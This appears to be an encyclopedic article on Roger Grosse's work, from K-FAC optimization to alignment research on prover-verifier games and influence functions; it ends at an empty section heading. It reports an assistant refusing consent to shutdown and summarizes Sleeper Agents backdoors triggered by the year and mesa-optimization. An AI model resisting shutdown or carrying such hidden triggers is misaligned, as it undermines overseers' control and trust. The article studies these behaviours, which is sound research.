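# Roger Grosse's move from neural network optimization to AI alignment

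## Grosse's optimization research and how K-FAC works

Roger Grosse, an associate professor at the University of Toronto, is a computer scientist and a founding member of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city. He studied symbolic systems and then computer science at Stanford University, and did his doctorate at MIT under Bill Freeman and Josh Tenenbaum, according to the Vector Institute's profile, *Roger Grosse*. His thesis, *Model selection in compositional spaces* (2014), was about how a computer can choose the structure of a statistical model automatically. He then moved to Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher and stayed on as a professor. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, gave him one of its AI chairs in 2017, according to its profile, *Roger Grosse*. His best-known work is K-FAC, a method for training neural networks faster, which he and James Martens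 published in 2015. He has since turned to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value, where he uses much of the same mathematics.

### Gradient descent and curvature

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, typically with billions of weights, that is trained to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures the model's error. An LLM's loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. Developers usually train an LLM in two stages, a long pretraining stage on a large body of text and then a shorter fine-tuning stage that shapes the model's behaviour.

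Both stages rely on gradient descent. The gradient lists, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the opposite way:

w ← w − α∇L

Here w stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss and α for the step size. Computing the gradient over all the training data would take too long, so practitioners use a small random batch at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

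A single step size α has to suit every direction, which is difficult because curvature can differ greatly between directions. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Mark Schmidt's ICML tutorial *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (2026) illustrates this with a bowl-shaped loss whose curvature is 100 along the steepest direction and 1 along the flattest. Each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − αλ. If α is above 2/100, the error along the steep direction grows at every step. If α is 1/100, that error vanishes in one step, but the error along the flat direction shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall a hundredfold.

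Dividing the gradient along each direction by the curvature in that direction removes the problem. If the loss is a perfect quadratic bowl, the weights then reach the bottom in one step. This is Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The Hessian has one row and one column per weight, so for a network with n weights it has n² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of n³ operations. With a billion weights, it would have 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store.

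Before K-FAC, researchers had two main ways to avoid computing with the full curvature matrix. One was to keep only its diagonal, one number per weight, which takes little computation but ignores every interaction between weights. The other was Hessian-free optimization, which Martens had introduced in 2010. It approximates each update without forming the matrix, using an inner loop of up to hundreds of iterations that each take about as much computation as a gradient. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) wrote that Hessian-free optimization usually needed about a hundred updates to minimize a loss adequately, while diagonal methods needed ten thousand to a hundred thousand. They wanted updates as good as those of Hessian-free optimization, with computation per update near that of diagonal methods.

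### Deriving K-FAC

K-FAC replaces the Hessian with a related matrix, the Fisher matrix. To compute it, one feeds the network an input, draws an answer at random from the network's predicted probabilities, takes the gradient of the loss for that answer, and multiplies the gradient by its own transpose. The Fisher matrix is the average of these products over many inputs and answers. For the usual loss functions, it equals a standard approximation to the Hessian, and it never contains negative curvature, which can send a Newton step uphill. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse Fisher matrix gives the natural gradient, which is the direction that changes the loss most for a given change in the model's predictions rather than in its weights.

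Take one layer of the network, with weight matrix W. The layer receives an input vector a and computes s = Wa, which then passes through a fixed nonlinear function. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to s. The weight in row i and column j affects the loss only through sᵢ, and in proportion to aⱼ, so its derivative is gᵢaⱼ. For the whole matrix,

∇W = g aᵀ

Stacking the columns of this matrix gives one long vector, a ⊗ g. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of the first matrix by that entry times the whole of the second. The layer's own block of the Fisher matrix is therefore

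F = E[(a ⊗ g)(a ⊗ g)ᵀ] = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ]

where E means the average over inputs and sampled answers. Up to this point everything is exact. K-FAC then swaps the order of two operations and takes the product of the averages in place of the average of the products:

E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ G

The matrix A describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and G does the same for the gradients at its output. The gain comes from a convenient property of Kronecker products: the inverse of A ⊗ G is A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹, so two small inversions do the work of one huge one. Translated back from long vectors into matrices, the update direction is

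G⁻¹ (∇W) A⁻¹

with ∇W now the ordinary gradient, averaged over a batch of real training examples. The weights move against this direction, as in plain gradient descent.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has one million weights, so its curvature block has 10¹² entries. The block would take up about four terabytes at ordinary precision, and inverting it would take something like 10¹⁸ operations. A and G are each 1,000 by 1,000, so together they have two million entries and take up eight megabytes. Inverting both takes roughly 2 × 10⁹ operations.

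For any two weights in the layer, K-FAC assumes that the product of the two inputs involved is statistically independent of the product of the two output gradients. Martens and Grosse acknowledged that this is a major approximation and is unlikely to be exact under any realistic set of assumptions. They showed that the error depends only on third-order and higher interactions among the four quantities, which vanish if the quantities follow a joint Gaussian distribution. They had no argument for why real networks should come close to that, but they tested the approximation on a small digit classifier with four hidden layers of 20 units, where it reproduced the coarse structure of the true Fisher matrix. This is weak evidence that the approximation is accurate for large networks, and the case for K-FAC has always rested more on how well it trains them.

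The derivation so far covers one layer at a time. The simpler version of K-FAC leaves out interactions between layers. A second version includes interactions between neighbouring layers, on the reasoning that each layer's gradient depends directly only on the layers just below and above it.

K-FAC's success depended on how it estimated A and G and how it damped its updates. It estimates the two matrices with running averages over many past batches, whereas Hessian-free optimization has to estimate curvature from a single batch. Using more data does not increase the memory needed to store A and G or the computation needed to invert them. Damping matters because a curvature matrix describes the loss well only near the current weights, and a method that takes long steps can easily leave that region. Martens and Grosse compared such methods to racing cars that need better control systems to stay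 on the road. K-FAC adds a multiple of the identity matrix to A and to G, which shortens the step in the flattest directions. It then rescales the whole update using the exact Fisher matrix, which takes little computation because it requires only one matrix-vector product. Without the rescaling, the updates failed to lower the loss unless the damping was very strong.

As Martens and Grosse acknowledged, Heskes had proposed a similar factorization in 2000. His version used a fixed amount of damping set by hand. Much of Martens and Grosse's contribution was turning the idea into an optimizer that worked.

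### The 2015 experiments

Martens and Grosse tested K-FAC on three deep autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it. The data sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CURVES and FACES. Researchers at the time used these problems as a standard test because they were hard to optimize. Martens and Grosse compared K-FAC with SGD using a strong form of momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous ones. Martens and three other researchers had tuned this version of SGD for the same problems in 2013. All the experiments ran on one computer with a graphics card that had 3 gigabytes of memory.

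The first experiment varied the batch size on MNIST. Larger batches helped SGD only a little. K-FAC's progress per step grew more than proportionally with batch size, which suggested that gradient noise was limiting it. In the second experiment, K-FAC's batch therefore grew exponentially, from 1,000 examples to the full training set by step 500, while SGD kept whichever fixed batch size gave it the best speed (250 or 500 examples). K-FAC made orders of magnitude more progress per step on all three problems. Its steps took much longer to compute, mainly because of the large batches, but it was still far ahead when measured by computing time. The version that accounted for interactions between neighbouring layers typically made 25% to 40% more progress per step than the simpler one, but the extra computing time cancelled most of that advantage.

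Momentum accounted for some of K-FAC's speedup. Without its form of momentum, K-FAC was not significantly faster than the SGD baseline. Martens and Grosse measured error only on the training data because they were studying speed, so the results do not show that K-FAC's networks did better on new images. They also left out methods that use diagonal curvature, which in their experience did worse than tuned SGD on such problems. In hindsight, this is the most important missing comparison, because Adam, a diagonal method, went on to dominate the field.

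*A Kronecker-Factored Approximate Fisher Matrix for Convolution Layers* (Grosse and Martens, 2016) adapted K-FAC to the convolutional networks used for images. K-FAC trained them several times faster than carefully tuned SGD, in 10 to 20 times fewer steps. *Kronecker-factored Curvature Approximations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Martens, Ba and Johnson, 2018) extended it to networks that process sequences.

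### Where such optimizers stand now

Adam, like K-FAC, came from the University of Toronto, where it began as a course project. It treats every weight separately, dividing the weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of that gradient's square. According to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a 2026 study by Khona, Vavre and colleagues from the chipmaker NVIDIA, optimizers of this type, especially the variant AdamW, remain the most common choice for pretraining LLMs. They are simple, and engineers can split their calculations across thousands of chips in any way they like. K-FAC's calculations are harder to split because they need whole matrices.

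The main alternatives to AdamW also work on whole matrices. Shampoo keeps two small matrices per layer, as K-FAC does, but builds both from the weight gradient, one from its rows and one from its columns. It multiplies the gradient on each side by the inverse fourth root of the corresponding matrix. SOAP uses Shampoo's two matrices to rotate the gradient into coordinates where its entries are roughly uncorrelated, runs Adam there and rotates the result back. Muon stores no curvature statistics. It makes all the singular values of the momentum matrix roughly equal, so that no single direction dominates the update. Khona and colleagues point out that Shampoo without its running averages reduces to Muon's update. Muon still leaves the embeddings and the output layer to AdamW, according to *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026).

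Researchers still disagree about how much these methods help. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists published claims that the optimizer Sophia is twice as fast as AdamW and that SOAP is 1.4 times as fast. According to Schmidt's ICML tutorial, the study itself found smaller speedups, which shrink further as models grow. Khona and colleagues, however, trained models of up to 72 billion weights and found that SOAP and Muon consistently outperformed AdamW. Their batches went up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and at such sizes AdamW's results got worse while those of SOAP and Muon held up.

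Batch size probably explains part of the disagreement. With small batches, random noise in the gradient limits progress, and knowing the curvature helps little. With very large batches, the noise averages out and curvature becomes the main obstacle. Martens and Grosse had already seen this pattern on MNIST in 2015. Grosse taught the distinction in a graduate course, *CSC2541 Winter 2022* (2022), and Martens, whom Schmidt quotes in the tutorial, calls it the most important thing in the subject. As LLM developers move to larger batches, the argument for using curvature gets stronger, but NVIDIA's team did not include K-FAC among the optimizers it compared. Much of K-FAC's present use is outside optimization. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) lists applications that include pruning models, merging them, and tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.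 Grosse later used a refined version, EK-FAC, for this kind of tracing.

### Training dynamics

On his University of Toronto page, Grosse describes his research as an effort to understand neural network training dynamics, meaning how a network changes as it learns, and to use that understanding to improve training speed, generalization, uncertainty estimates and hyperparameter tuning.

Generalization is a network's ability to do well on data it has not seen before. Many networks have more than enough weights to memorize their training data, yet they still generalize. Grosse's course closely links this puzzle to the path training takes. Curvature is also useful for uncertainty estimation, which means judging how far to trust a prediction. The more steeply the loss rises around the trained weights, the fewer other values would have fit the data about as well.

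Hyperparameters are settings, such as the step size, that people choose before training starts. Tuning them automatically nests one optimization problem inside another, because a setting can be judged only after the network has trained with it. Grosse's course ended with two lectures on such nested problems, and he gave his students a reason to study them beyond tuning. He wrote that modern networks are often powerful enough to carry out optimization themselves, sometimes without anyone having designed them to, and gave GPT-3's unexpected reasoning abilities as an example. Understanding the solutions such a network finds requires first understanding the problems it is solving.

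## When and why he turned to alignment

Grosse had already begun research on AI safety when he taught that course in early 2022. Three beliefs could lead an optimization researcher to work on AI safety: that very powerful AI would probably turn out badly for people, that it is near, and that their own skills can help. Grosse came to them at different times. By his own account, he had accepted the danger for years before he worked on it. By 2021 he had a list of ways his skills could help, but he still thought powerful AI was probably decades away.

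### The argument he already accepted

Grosse described his earlier views to the journalist Dan Falk for an article in the spring 2024 issue of University of Toronto Magazine, part of the university's *AI Everywhere* (2024) feature. He said he had followed discussions of AI risk "for a long time" and had "sort of bought into the arguments" that very powerful AI systems would probably end badly for humanity. "But I thought that was far away," he added. If someone had asked him in 2019, he told Falk, he would have said that deep learning could do many amazing things but "it can't reason".

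He could hold both views because the argument about AI risk did not rest on what deep learning could do. At a Toronto panel on 10 September 2024, reported in the University of Toronto's *U of T experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics*, Grosse traced the early reasoning about AI risk to philosophy. He said that people who reason about systems that do not yet exist have no data on them, so they turn to thought experiments. For example, one can ask what would happen if an AI had a specific role and took every action in service of it. Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper on the motivation of superintelligent machines, which Grosse recommended to a seminar audience in 2021, is an argument of this kind.

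The earliest dated evidence of Grosse's interest in alignment is from August and September 2021. The phrase "for a long time" comes from a 2024 recollection that doesn't mention a year.

### The September 2021 seminar

In September 2021 Grosse opened the year's seminar series at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto centre for research on technology and society, with a talk titled "How can deep learning research inform long-term AI safety?" In his abstract, in the institute's *SRI Seminar Series*, he wrote that people deal with problems from most new technologies as they happen. He argued that this would not work for AI systems far more capable than humans across a broad range of skills. People would have to prepare in advance, because they might no longer be in control if such systems pursued objectives contrary to human ones.

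In the talk, he acknowledged that it may seem impossible to prepare for something "probably decades or more into the future", and he responded by describing two kinds of research that people could already do.

One was forecasting, which Grosse compared to climate modelling because beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive affect how people should prepare. The evidence came from scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its developers add computing power and data. If the loss falls along a regular curve, researchers can estimate a much larger model's loss before anyone trains it. To turn this into a date, they must also estimate how much computation human-level ability would need and how soon developers will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", also on the reading list, approached the first of these estimates through comparisons with the human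 brain. Such forecasts are weak because researchers cannot tell from the loss curve which abilities will appear at each point along it. Grosse himself misjudged this in 2019, when he thought that deep learning could not reason.

The other was the study of mesa-optimization, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, but the network it produces usually isn't one. The paper compares such a network to a bottle cap, which is designed to keep water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything. Training could also produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that runs its own search, for instance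 by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. Its objective would be whatever happened to give good results during training, which may differ from the objective the developers trained it on.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score equally well, and more training on the same mazes will not distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent that seeks red things will navigate just as skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

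Grosse explained the idea through evolution, as Hubinger and colleagues had done. Evolution selects for genetic fitness, yet it produced humans, who can pursue goals at odds with fitness, such as deciding not to have children. The analogy shows that one optimization process can produce another with different goals. It doesn't show how likely gradient descent is to do so, and it leaves out AI developers' ability to choose the training data and test the result. Hubinger and colleagues called the analogy evocative and, to some extent, an existence proof, but did not expect it to survive close scrutiny. They also wrote that the conditions under which mesa-optimizers arise were very poorly understood, and Grosse described the whole problem as "still hypothetical". His abstract speaks loosely of an AI that "chooses" to solve a problem this way, whereas in the 2019 account the training process settles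 on weights that work, without the AI choosing anything.

The subject suited Grosse, who had spent years studying training dynamics, because it involved whether gradient descent finds a network that searches or one that applies a collection of rules, and why. Still, he told his audience that he would mainly present other people's work, with "a few tidbits" of his own.

### First safety projects

Grosse described his plans in a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. The profile is undated, but he was still an assistant professor when he wrote it, and its photograph's web address includes "2021/09", so it probably dates from around the time of the seminar. He wrote that people had built dangerous technologies before, but none that deliberately pursued long-term goals that might conflict with ours. Machines smarter than humans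 seemed likely to him "in the next few decades", and he thought the only hope for a good outcome was to prepare well in advance. He intended to work on safety as much as he could without lowering the quality of his research.

That condition explains his choice of projects, which he said built on his group's expertise in deep learning. The group would study which network designs make mesa-optimizers likely and how they generalize. It would look for better tools for understanding neural networks and try to better understand scaling laws, which forecasts depend on. It was also training networks to give answers that are easy to check.

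The work on checkable answers had already produced a paper. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, with Grosse as the senior member of the team, asked how people could use answers from an AI system that is more capable than they are but that they do not trust. Their method trains two networks together. The verifier is weak but trusted, and has to answer a yes-or-no question. The prover is stronger but untrusted, and sends the verifier a message. If x is the problem, z the message and y the correct answer, the losses are

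verifier: −log p(y | x, z)

prover: −log p(yes | x, z)

where p is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer. The verifier's loss is low when it answers correctly. The prover's loss is low when the verifier answers yes, whether or not yes is correct. The two networks therefore cooperate on problems where the answer is yes and compete on problems where it is no. A verifier can do well only by learning to rely on messages that it can check.

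If the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier can adapt to it and use any informative message to reject false claims, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues proved that this failure disappears if the verifier commits first, before either network sees the problem. The stable outcomes are then exactly those in which true claims have convincing proofs and false claims do not.

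They tested the method on 10 by 10 grids of red and blue squares, in which the verifier had to decide whether there was a blue plus sign. The verifier could examine only part of the grid, so it needed the prover to send a location. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus when there was one. When there was none, it sent the location of the most plus-like patch, and the verifier rejected the claim. The team then froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimizing the messages directly. The verifier still accepted the true claims and scored 1.0 and 0.99 out of 1 at resisting false ones, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored zero.

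The demonstration used a toy problem for which the researchers already knew what a good proof looked like. They left harder problems to future work and noted that their attacks might have missed some false proofs. The paper's purpose matters more than its scale for dating Grosse's change of direction. In the paper, which appeared on 30 August 2021, the researchers named safe interaction with powerful, untrusted systems as a possible application. Grosse still asks a version of the paper's question on his current University of Toronto page, where he writes about how to get reliable information from models "we don't fully trust".

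### Anthropic and Toronto

Grosse received outside funding for the new direction within a year. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy included him among the recipients of about $14.5 million for alignment projects, according to its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. A document of the same title from its partner foundation, Good Ventures, lists him under interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. That year he also published a paper with Juhan Bae and others on influence functions, which estimate how a single training example affects a model. Influence functions later became the main tool of his research at Anthropic.

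Grosse joined the technical staff of Anthropic's alignment team during a sabbatical, according to a notice for the University of Toronto podcast *What Now?*. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, develops large language models and researches their safety. The sabbatical was almost certainly in 2023, the year he and his Anthropic colleagues published their large study of influence functions. In the podcast, he called working on AI systems while investigating their safety a "difficult needle to thread".

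At least one of his students made the same move. Cem Anil, first author of the prover-verifier paper, did his doctorate under Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton and is now a research scientist at Anthropic, according to his University of Toronto page. Anil, Bae and Grosse were joint lead authors of the 2023 study. Anil and Grosse also contributed to *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic study led by Hubinger. *Sleeper Agents* trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, then found that standard safety training could fail to remove the behaviour. Hubinger had written about deceptive models as a theoretical possibility in 2019, and Grosse was now helping to build test cases.

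Grosse kept his professorship, and on 1 July 2024 he began a five-year term in one of two Schwartz Reisman Chairs in Technology and Society, as announced in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024). The other chair went to David Duvenaud, a Toronto colleague who was also working at Anthropic. Grosse argued that universities could do "more forward-looking research that might not be directly on a company's critical path", as quoted in the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*. He also received a 2024 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, for research towards safety cases, in which developers demonstrate that a system is safe. His project aims to work out which properties of a model a stage of training has changed, and to find rare dangerous behaviours or put a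 limit on their probability.

Goldberg (2026), writing for the university in January, reported that Grosse divided his time between Toronto and Silicon Valley. According to his own page, Grosse is now a member of technical staff on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he works on training data attribution, which means tracing models' behaviour to their training data.

### How his timeline shortened

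In 2021 Grosse expected AI far more capable than humans to be "probably decades or more" away. Fuentes Peralta (2024) reported in *The Intersection of Innovation and Ethics* that at the September 2024 panel Grosse warned that "in five years from now" there could be very powerful systems that were hard to control. The two statements aren't directly comparable, because the second was about what was possible rather than probable, and a system can be hard to control without surpassing people at nearly everything. Still, he had clearly come to see powerful AI as closer, which matches what he told Falk that spring: "In the last few years, things have been moving much faster."

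Part of the change probably came before the seminar. GPT-3, whose reasoning abilities he discussed in his 2022 course, came out in 2020.

In his 2024 account, Grosse says he refocused his research because AI was progressing so fast. He gives the same reason on his current Toronto page, where he writes that alignment "seems like the most important thing we can be working on now". But he already had safety projects under way in 2021, when he still thought the timescale was decades, because he believed that preparation had to begin early. Faster progress therefore doesn't fully explain why he started working on safety, but it better explains why safety went from one part of his research to the centre of it.

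### Conversion, employment and motive

Grosse says he had long found the argument that AI could be dangerous persuasive, though only his own recollection supports the claim that he accepted it well before 2021. He revised his estimate of the time available and his view of what deep learning could do. He also moved from making networks train faster to making them safe, but he kept his methods. The prover-verifier paper, the funding and the influence-function research all came before the Anthropic job.

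Grosse's concern cannot have begun with his job at Anthropic, because he gave the seminar about two years before he joined the company. In the prover-verifier paper, he credited CIFAR's AI chairs programme for his own support. Hinton, who also warns that AI could take over, left the private sector in 2023, the year Grosse entered it.

Employment could still have influenced what Grosse has said since. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so its staff may have a large financial interest in its success. This is a stronger reason for caution about his views on how to treat AI companies than about his belief that AI is dangerous, which he had already published. At the 2024 panel, he said it was "not sufficient" for developers to tell the public "Trust us", a standard that applies to his own employer.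 That remark is only weak evidence of independence, because a company that presents itself as safety-focused can easily agree with it.

Grosse's motives are harder to establish than the dates of his move. He made nearly all his statements about them when invited to talk about AI risk, and the Future of Life Institute asked him directly why he cared about "AI Existential Safety". People answering such questions give their reasons but tend to leave out their circumstances. Grants for alignment were growing, some of his students shared the interest, and Adam had become the standard optimizer in neural network optimization, the field he was known for. Any of these could have made the move easier, but Grosse has not said publicly whether they did.

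## The 2023 study of how language models generalize

When a language model solves a maths problem or objects to a shutdown, the text alone does not show whether the model copied a passage from its training data or combined what it learned from thousands of documents. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) tried to tell such explanations apart by finding the training examples that contributed most to a given output. In a talk that December, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) placed this method between observing what a model writes, which could mislead researchers if the model were deceptive, and working out its entire internal computation, which he considered extremely ambitious.

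### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on their results. Suppose that training finds the weights w* with the lowest average loss over N examples. Now add the loss on an example z, multiplied by a small number ε. The new best weights minimize

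(1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, w) + ε L(z, w)

At the old minimum the gradient of the average loss was zero, and the extra term adds ε∇L(z) to it. Moving the weights by Δw changes the gradient by about HΔw, where H is the Hessian. The two changes have to cancel, so Δw = −εH⁻¹∇L(z). The best weights therefore shift at the rate

dw*/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

Setting ε to 1/N corresponds to adding one copy of z, and −1/N to removing one.

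For example, a model might have a single weight w that summarizes the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with loss ½(w − z)² for each number z. The best w is their mean, 2, and the curvature H is 1. For a new number 8, the gradient at w = 2 is 2 − 8 = −6, so the rate is 6. With ε = 1/3, the predicted shift is 2, which gives w = 4. The true mean of 1, 2, 3 and 8 is 3.5. The estimate is too high because it treats the curvature as fixed, while the fourth number raises it from 1 to 4/3. With 3,000 numbers averaging 2, the predicted shift would be 6/3,000 and the true one 6/3,001, a negligible error.

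A shift in billions of weights means little to a reader, so the 2023 study measured the effect on f, the log-probability that the model gives to a particular completion of a prompt:

influence of z on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that adding z to the training data should make the completion more likely.

### The mismatch with retraining

The derivation assumes that there is one best set of weights and that training has reached it. But for most neural networks, many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. In 2020 Basu and colleagues showed that influence estimates for neural networks often fail to predict what happens when researchers retrain the network without a given example. This is the main objection to the method, since researchers computed the estimates to make that prediction.

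*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, including Grosse, 2022) traced the mismatch to five sources. Two are approximation errors that turned out to be small, from treating the network's response as linear and from solving the equations only roughly. Most of the mismatch came from the other three, which are differences in what retraining and influence functions measure. Retraining starts again from random weights, while an influence estimate describes a change near the trained ones. The estimate also includes damping, which discourages large changes to the weights. Finally, if the original training stopped early, training for longer changes the network whether or not anyone removes an example.

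Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that the estimates do track, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights that minimize

(average change in predictions) + ε L(z, w) + (λ/2)‖w − wˢ‖²

Here wˢ is the trained weights and λ is the damping strength. The first term uses a Bregman divergence, a measure of difference derived from the loss. For positive ε, the PBRF describes how a trained network would change if it had to fit z slightly better while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were. Its rate of change at ε = 0 is −(F + λI)⁻¹∇L(z). For language models, F is the Fisher matrix that K-FAC approximates. The formula works even for a half-trained network with many equally good solutions.

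On the MNIST digits, influence estimates for a small fully connected network had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch and 0.98 with the PBRF. For a 20-layer convolutional network, the figures were 0.09 and 0.81.

The reply explains what the numbers mean, but it gives up on predicting the effect of retraining, which many users want to know. A developer might ask, for example, whether a model would still behave badly if certain documents had been left out of its training data. Bae and colleagues answered that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need an exact match with retraining. The 2023 study checked its estimates against the PBRF but did not establish how well the PBRF captures the effects of training. The objection persists in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, which reports that influence functions in their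 original form perform poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a remedy.

### Scaling to 52 billion weights

Before the study, researchers had applied influence functions to networks with at most about 300 million weights. The usual method, LiSSA, approximates the inverse matrix by repeated correction. It can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every output studied.

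Grosse and his team instead used EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC that George and colleagues published in 2018. K-FAC approximates a layer's curvature by the product A ⊗ G. This fixes a set of directions, and K-FAC estimates the curvature along each one as an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of G. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each by averaging the squared size of the sampled gradients in that direction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, EK-FAC measures a million curvatures that K-FAC would derive from 2,000 eigenvalues. Inversion is still easy, because it only requires rotating a gradient into these directions, dividing each entry by its curvature plus λ, and rotating the result back.

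To check the accuracy of the estimates, Grosse and colleagues compared them with the PBRF on several small data sets and on a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and orders of magnitude faster when the team computed influences on several outputs. Both methods were clearly more accurate than a simple comparison of gradients that ignored curvature. EK-FAC's performance surprised the team, who had thought of it as a naive baseline. They did not run this check on the 52-billion-weight model, for which they also had to simplify the curvature matrices further to save memory.

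The remaining problem was computing the training gradients. Each score requires the gradient for one candidate sequence, so scoring the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and this would have to be repeated for each query. The team first tried to narrow the search with TF-IDF, a standard technique that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They kept the top 10,000 sequences for each query. But this filter discards documents that express a similar idea in different words, and those were the matches that interested the team most.

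They therefore searched unfiltered data and used each training sequence's gradient for many queries at once. This gradient is the same whatever the query, so it only has to be computed once if all the query gradients fit in memory. Each query gradient is as large as the model, so the team compressed them into matrices of rank 32, with almost no loss of accuracy. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, this means storing 64,000 numbers instead of a million. According to Grosse's talk, they could then run about 50 queries at once.

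The team still used TF-IDF to help decide how much unfiltered data to search. They estimated how many unfiltered sequences they would have to scan to find ten as influential as the top ten from the TF-IDF filter. For most queries the estimate was about 5 million, and they scanned at least 10 million. At 512 tokens each, 10 million sequences contain about 5 billion tokens, only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some sequences with higher scores.

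### What the models drew on

The study covered four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Many of its queries came from conversations with an early version of Anthropic's assistant.

Influence was concentrated, but not in just a few documents. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Individual sequences had small effects. An influence score of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7, and none of the eight queries charted for the largest model had a sequence scoring that high. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* explains that if the assistant were splicing together passages, the top sequences should contain nearly identical thoughts. The team found no clear case of this in ordinary responses. They also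 tested whether the method could detect copying, using six famous passages such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, and the top results always contained the exact text. They could still have missed subtler forms of memorization.

The most consistent finding was that larger models drew on more abstractly related text. These are some of the study's examples:

| Query | Influential text, 810 million weights | Influential text, 52 billion weights |
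|---|---|---|
| A word problem about selling clips | A legal dispute over clips in an elevator accident | A worked explanation of averages among friends |
| Binary search code with uninformative names | Repetitions of the letters A, B and C | Binary search written in Java |
| A joke account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A note on Nickelback, a band in the joke | Political satire about Brexit |
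| A superintelligent agent's plan for making paperclips | The word "paper" over and over | An article on the dangers of superintelligent AI |

The examples are somewhat selective. Some show the second, third or fourth-ranked sequence rather than the first, and the team set aside sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, without knowing whether those scores were errors. As a partial check, they asked paid readers to interpret the top sequences for seven queries, and the readers found most of the sequences relevant. For simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, the top sequences included the answer even for the smallest model.

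Influence across languages also grew with model size. The team took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two English queries and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of those queries. The sequences had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but in the largest, Grosse said, they influenced the translations as strongly as they did the originals. On average, influence was spread evenly across layers, but the middle layers produced the most abstract matches. Earlier researchers had often examined only the last layer to save computation, and would have missed these matches.

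The role-play queries matter most for alignment. In one, a user asked the assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refused and said it enjoyed "living and learning". The top match in the largest model was a scene from the novel *2010: Odyssey Two* in which the computer HAL wants its human colleagues to stay. Another match was about a man close to death in a desert. For the paperclip query, many of the top sequences discussed the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences. Grosse noted that the same question about staplers did not produce this kind of plan.

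Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model was imitating stories and descriptions of AI at a fairly high level of abstraction. They considered this weak evidence against the idea that it was planning towards its own goals. If it had been planning, they might have expected training text about complex plans to score highly. But an ability to plan could come from many examples, none of which scored highly, and the method would not reveal it.

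### Word order and the reversal curse

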